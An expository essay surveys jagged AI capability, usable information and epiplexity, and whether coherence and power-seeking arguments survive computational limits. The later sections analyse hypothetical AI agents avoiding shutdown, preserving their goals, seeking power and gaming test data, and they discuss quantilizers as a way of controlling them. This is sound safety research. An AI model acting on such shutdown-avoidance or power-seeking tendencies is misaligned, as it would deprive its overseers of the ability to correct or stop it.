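Researchers call language models' intelligence "jagged" because the models do well on some tasks and badly on others that seem no harder. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports models that could handle advanced mathematics but struggled with basic arithmetic. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) discusses a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept failing at a task involving chess positions, even though it could have checked whether its positions were valid using chess software it had already imported. The paper attributes such failures to weak metacognition, the ability to monitor and adjust one's own thinking, but acknowledges that a new release may fix this case. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) instead emphasises training, which improves some abilities much more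 than others because they reduce the training error more.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well, because people cannot tell where it is unreliable. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and its user, working alone, would get 20 wrong. A user who cannot tell which answers are wrong should accept them all. But suppose the user notices that 8 of the 10 errors fall in one group of 15 questions. Answering only those 15 alone would reduce the total to about 5 errors, 3 from the user and 2 from the model. The model is then no longer efficient relative to this user, even though its accuracy has not changed.

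### Randomness depends on the observer

Errors that look random to one observer may follow a pattern that another can compute. A pseudorandom generator is an extreme example. It turns a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses by more than a negligible margin. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, anyone with the seed can compute them all. An observer with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, find the one that matches the first few hundred bits, and predict the rest, but an observer with realistic computing power can only guess. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on closely related assumptions.

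Shannon's measures of information ignore this difference between observers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore begin with the set V of prediction rules that an observer can use. The usable information that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log(probability given to the true answer) that any rule in V achieves using X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

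Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack or wait, and sends the order in code. The coded message carries one bit of Shannon information about the plan, but no usable information for an observer who can't break the code. If attack orders tend to be longer, and the observer can guess the plan correctly 80% of the time from length alone, the message carries about 0.28 bits of usable information. Decoding it raises this to one bit, even though processing a message can never add Shannon information about the plan.

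The same measure distinguishes the easy digits of π from the hard ones, because a digit's position provides usable information only to someone who can compute the digit. But it doesn't measure how much work the computation takes.

In other words, an agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer when nothing the observer sees helps them predict the direction of the agent's errors. The board position always determined when KataGo would misjudge a ring of stones, but before 2022 human players apparently had no rule for recognising those positions.

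Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what looks random to a limited observer from the structure that the observer can learn. Among the programs P that can assign probabilities to data X within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. For the chosen program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, the amount of learnable structure, and the second is its time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the short program "every bit is equally likely" describes them as well as any other. Finzi and colleagues proved that a pseudorandom string looks almost the same to any polynomial-time observer, with nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Its Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed.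 *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets, where prices may follow a partly deterministic process that an investor with limited computing power still has to discover.

A limited observer can also have more to learn than an unlimited one. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which cells on a grid are on or off at each step. An observer with enough computing power needs only the rules, because it can simulate every cell. A weaker observer can instead learn to recognise the moving shapes the rules produce and predict how they will interact. Finding the best program for a given time limit is intractable, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. They warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what an observer learns will help with any particular task.

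## Do arguments for coherence and power-seeking survive computational limits?

An observer who cannot predict a stronger agent's actions might still use two arguments to infer what all capable agents have in common. The first, a coherence argument, is that an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser exposes itself to a sure or avoidable loss, so capable agents should come to resemble maximisers. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with many different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The usual versions of both arguments assume that the agent has unlimited computation.

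### Sure losses and who can inflict them

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay €1 for any swap it prefers. If it holds A, a trader can swap it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging €1 each time. The agent has then paid €3 and holds what it started with. This series of trades is called a money pump. A Dutch book is a set of bets that exploits inconsistent probabilities in a similar way. An agent that gives both "rain" and "no rain" a probability of 0.6 will pay €0.60 for a ticket worth €1 if it rains and another €0.60 for one worth €1 if it doesn't. It spends €1.20 and gets back €1 whether or not it rains.

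Computational limits change who can inflict a sure loss on an agent. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. The smaller prime must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and an agent that cannot factor the number might reasonably give each digit a probability of ¼. It would then accept €0.25 for a ticket that pays €1 if a chosen digit is correct. A bettor who can factor the number can buy the winning ticket, but an equally limited bettor doesn't know which one to buy. The agent's loss to the first bettor shows only that the bettor has more computing power. A limited agent can reasonably aim to avoid sure losses to bettors with no more computing power than it has, which is close to being efficient relative to them.

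*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that we cannot expect probabilities estimated with limited computation to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. For example, the laws require equivalent statements to have equal probabilities, but recognising that two statements are equivalent may require a long proof. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard called logical induction. A reasoner meets it if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit from the reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. *ARCHES* notes that their theory does not estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

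Even an agent that could remove its inconsistencies may have no reason to. Checking 100 options for cycles of three means examining 161,700 triples, which takes about 45 hours at one per second. If the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair, it can instead count how many others each option beats. Its preferences contain no cycle if and only if all 100 counts are different. This takes 4,950 comparisons, or under an hour and a half at the same rate. That is still a poor use of time if the agent can lose at most €3. It could instead refuse to buy back anything it has given up, which would limit its loss in the example to €2.

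### A standard for agents that learn from tests

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop the assumption of logical omniscience, partly because it leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent. Suppose a predictor who knows the agent's program puts €1 in whichever of two boxes the agent will not take. A logically omniscient agent would know which box it was going to take, and therefore that the other box held the money. It would then take the other box, which contradicts what it knew.

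Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that reliably lead to the high rewards they predict. Suppose that each day it can choose between €0.15 and a ticket that pays €1 if a particular digit of π is 7, with the digit further along each day. Following the hypothesis "take the ticket and get €1" yields only about €0.10 on average, so the agent learns to ignore it. If a fast program could identify the 7s, the hypothesis "take the ticket when the program outputs 7" would predict the reward correctly, and the agent would have to follow it on those days. If no efficient hypothesis predicts the digits, the agent learns that the ticket is worth €0.10 and takes the €0.15.

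The standard proposed by Oesterheld and colleagues gives a sensible answer to Savage's problem over a long series of bets, but not for a single ticket, because it constrains only long-run behavior. An agent can make any finite number of foolish decisions and still meet it. Repeated testing is also dangerous when a mistake is permanent, since an agent that tests "touch the live cable" may not survive. For games between several agents that meet the standard, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a result describing the range of outcomes players can settle into. The standard therefore doesn't pick out a single way to play.

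### Do agents drift towards coherence?

If incoherence leads to losses, we might expect agents to become more coherent as they become more capable. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that coherence alone rules out no behaviour. A creature that twitches on the ground maximises expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Similarly, a passenger who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home has not been money-pumped if they wanted the trip.

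Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that an agent's internal preferences matter as well as its actions. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to evening visits only. The user now pays $6 for less than the original membership offered. We could invent a utility function that favours this sequence, but if the program's goals are gym access and money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, it is doing badly by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its designers also have a reason to repair it, and less wasteful programs may replace it. Grace expects such changes to make agents better at pursuing ordinary goals, and rarely to produce anything like the twitching creature.

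Grace admits that nobody knows how strong this force is, and points out that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Computational limits are one reason it could be weak. If finding and fixing the inconsistency costs more than the few dollars it wastes, a limited agent should leave it alone. We should expect the most coherence where losses are large, frequent and easy to trace.

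Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, doubted that AI systems must become more rational as they become more capable. An image classifier could achieve perfect accuracy by changing its test data so that every picture showed a cat, yet ordinary training methods do not seem to find this strategy even when it is available. Krueger suspected that self-improvement has limits, just as repeatedly adding 1 never produces an infinite number. A system that never considers changing its data may never acquire a reason to start. But some limits are easy to get around. For example, OpenAI researchers believed that a simulated robot without any memory sometimes stored information in the position of its arms.

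Discussing Krueger's post, Abram Demski argued that even a 1% chance of convergent rationality has most of the same practical implications, so any safety plan that assumes it away needs strong evidence. Krueger replied that researchers should aim to reduce risk as fast as possible, which might mean making dangerous-looking methods safer instead of waiting for a solution that is almost certain to work. Shah expected goal-directed AI simply because people will build it to achieve their own goals, and Krueger agreed that this was the larger source of risk. This argument doesn't depend on money pumps, so computational limits do little to weaken it.

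### Power-seeking without optimal choice

Suppose an AI system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goals and draw each outcome's utility independently from the same distribution, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best. A perfect optimiser therefore continues three times out of four. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for optimal policies in Markov decision processes.

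*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that an agent need not be optimal to tend to seek power. The tendency depends on whether changing the agent's parameters, such as the utilities it gives to outcomes, can redirect its choice. A decision rule is n-retargetable from shutdown to continuing if every parameter setting that favours shutdown has n rearrangements that favour continuing, and no two such settings share any of these rearrangements. At least n times as many settings then favour continuing as favour shutdown. In the example, four different utilities can be arranged in 24 ways, and the optimiser shuts down in 6 of them and continues in 18.

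The next table shows how often agents using other rules continue, assuming that each outcome is acceptable half the time and that a satisficer chooses an outcome at random if none is acceptable.

| Decision rule | Continues |
|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 75% |
| Choose the worst outcome | 75% |
| Choose any outcome at random | 75% |
| Choose evenly among acceptable outcomes | 75% |
| Take the first acceptable outcome, checking shutdown first | 48% |
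| Take the first acceptable outcome, checking shutdown last | 92% |
| Compare only the immediate rewards of the two actions | 50% |
| Always shut down | 0% |

The top four rules give the same result because they distinguish outcomes only by their utilities. The result doesn't depend on intelligence, since a rule that always picks the worst outcome continues just as often. A satisficer that searches in a fixed order also distinguishes outcomes by their place in that order, so its behaviour depends on when it considers shutdown.

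The planner that looks only one step ahead sees two actions and has no reason to favour either. But a short horizon does not always have this effect. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli compare moving down with four other first actions: left, right, up and jump. If the rewards are random, a planner that cares only about the immediate reward chooses one of those four 80% of the time. The result depends on how many options the planner can tell apart on each side of the comparison.

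Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because developers want to direct them at many different tasks. But their theorem concerns the proportion of possible settings that lead to a given choice, and developers don't pick settings at random.

### From more options to catastrophe

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an ideally rational superintelligence would do if its desires were random. Gallow finds that it would be somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later, and acts that preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and then choose *a* or *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it a third outcome, *a* with altered desires. If the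 values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time.

An agent that tends to keep its options open may still risk its life. In one of Gallow's cases, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an agent with random desires that commits to a whole plan will probably play. Gallow also stresses that a choice can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. He concludes that these tendencies at most weakly support the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

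Extra options can also be worth less to a limited agent because, as Gallow notes, choosing among more options takes more deliberation. Suppose each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that takes an outcome without examining it gets 0.5 on average. If it examines one first, keeps it when its value is above 0.5, and otherwise takes an unexamined one, it gets 0.625 on average. If examining an outcome reduces its payoff by more than the 0.125 gain, the agent should not examine any, and having three options is worth no more than having one.

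Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent won't necessarily seize power at humanity's expense just because power would be useful to it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. He also argues that Turner's 2021 theorems concern avoiding shutdown, and that the claim that agents will avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that they will disempower humanity.

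Thorstad also challenges the counting argument with a thought experiment in which designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep. If Dreamland contains ten outcomes and continuing still leads to three, an optimiser with random utilities enters Dreamland 10 times out of 13. If real agents would behave this way, the danger has an easy solution. If they would instead see Dreamland as just another form of shutdown, we cannot predict what they will do by counting states.

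A defender could answer that we should count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about. Many goals concern the outside world, where resources and survival make more outcomes possible, and few concern the number of sheep. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes something about which goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

Thorstad objects to random goals for a similar reason. Suppose a kind person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the values they give the four outcomes would favour one of the crimes, but this doesn't make them likely to commit it. Training and upbringing make some values much more likely than others. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Krámar tried to take training into account. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent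 with its training rewards, and proved under some simplifying assumptions that it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their approach removes the goals that training rules out, but we still need to know how likely each remaining goal is.

Thorstad expects capable systems to understand what people want, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows the model could recognise the right answer in a conversation, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task.

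### When a limited agent changes itself

The argument that agents preserve their goals also depends on how well they optimise. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfect maximiser loses nothing from being able to modify itself if it foresees the effects and judges them by its current utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that this no longer holds when the agent optimises imperfectly.

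They consider an agent whose choices are within ε of the best possible discounted utility when it starts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. At step t, the expected loss compared with keeping the original policy can be as high as

min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.01 at the start, about 1 after 44 steps, and 10 after 66 steps. Since 10 is the most any agent could earn from then on, the modified agent may have become completely useless.

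Discounting explains how a small error can do this. At the start, the agent values a reward 66 steps away at about a thousandth of an immediate one. If it replaces itself with a program that works perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing, it therefore calculates a loss of less than 0.01, which is within its margin of error. With γ = 0.99, the limit takes about 917 steps to reach its maximum.

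Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this model. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 at γ = 0.9. This loss does not grow over time because the agent never adopts a successor it rates as worse, and its ratings are nearly correct.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline this way. They assume that the agent can modify itself without restriction and that nobody corrects it. The later losses also matter only to someone who cares about the future more than the agent's discount factor implies. Its designers may well care more, and might have chosen a low discount factor just to make planning easier. An agent that knew it made such errors might be more reluctant to modify itself, but the model does not include this self-knowledge.

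### Will the mistakes be random or systematic?

An AI system that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that makes unrelated mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) studies the difference by running models repeatedly on the same tasks and dividing their errors into bias and variance. It defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 50, a model that always answers 60 has an incoherence of 0, and a model that answers 40 or 60 equally often has an incoherence of 1.

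The researchers found that errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several of them. They conclude that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

Random error can make up a growing share of a model's total error without systematic error becoming less harmful or random error increasing. If squared bias falls from 50 to 10 and variance from 50 to 20, incoherence (variance's share of the total) rises from 50% to 67%, although both kinds of error have shrunk. Developers can also reduce variance by running a model several times and combining the answers, but this leaves the bias in place. The study is evidence against the assumption that more capable models automatically become coherent maximisers, but it doesn't show that they have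 no harmful tendencies.

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) measures how far a model's answers fall short of the most valuable ones. Qian and He report that training models on human preferences reduces this shortfall without eliminating it. Combining several answers also reduces it, and so does longer reasoning, though with diminishing returns. These results are compatible with the other study, since a model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of them are random.

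Qian and He define rational reasoning as the best that a model could achieve with any setting of its parameters, which resembles bounded optimality. But in their tests on mathematics and programming, they measure models against a perfect score, so every wrong answer counts as irrational, even if no setting of the model's parameters could have solved the problem.

### Satisficers and quantilizers as safer designs

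If extreme plans come from maximising, a designer might instead build an AI that satisfices in Simon's sense. Suppose it accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing 100 paperclips. Ordering them from a shop qualifies, but so does seizing a factory or building a second AI that maximises the number of paperclips. Whether the satisficer is safe depends on which acceptable plan it finds first, as the shutdown example shows. A very strict standard can make it less safe, because ordinary plans may not qualify if the AI must be 99.9999% certain of success.

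Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 to control which plans an AI considers. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and chooses at random from the top fraction q, ranked by utility. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If a person would choose a disastrous plan once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000, however highly it ranks the plan.

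A limited agent can come close to this by drawing 100 plans from the base distribution and taking the best. Ortega and Braun's penalty for departing from a default gives no such guarantee. If the same one-in-a-million plan has a utility 20/β higher than every other plan, an agent following their formula chooses it more than 99% of the time.

A quantilizer can also shut down more reliably than an optimiser. Suppose the base policy shuts down 90% of the time when someone asks it to. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer continues at most 0.1/0.5 = 20% of the time, whatever its utility function, compared with 75% for the optimiser with random utilities in the earlier example.

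This protection limits what the agent can achieve. With q = 0.01, it does about as well as a person's best attempt out of 100, so it is unlikely to find a plan that people would almost never think of. Lowering q improves the plans but weakens the guarantee. Once q reaches a millionth, the guarantee no longer limits the chance of the one-in-a-million disaster.

The risk also accumulates. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%. The guarantee depends on how rarely the base distribution chooses disastrous plans. If the base distribution is an AI model that imitates people, and it chooses the disastrous plan once in 1,000 times instead of once in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose it as often as one time in ten.
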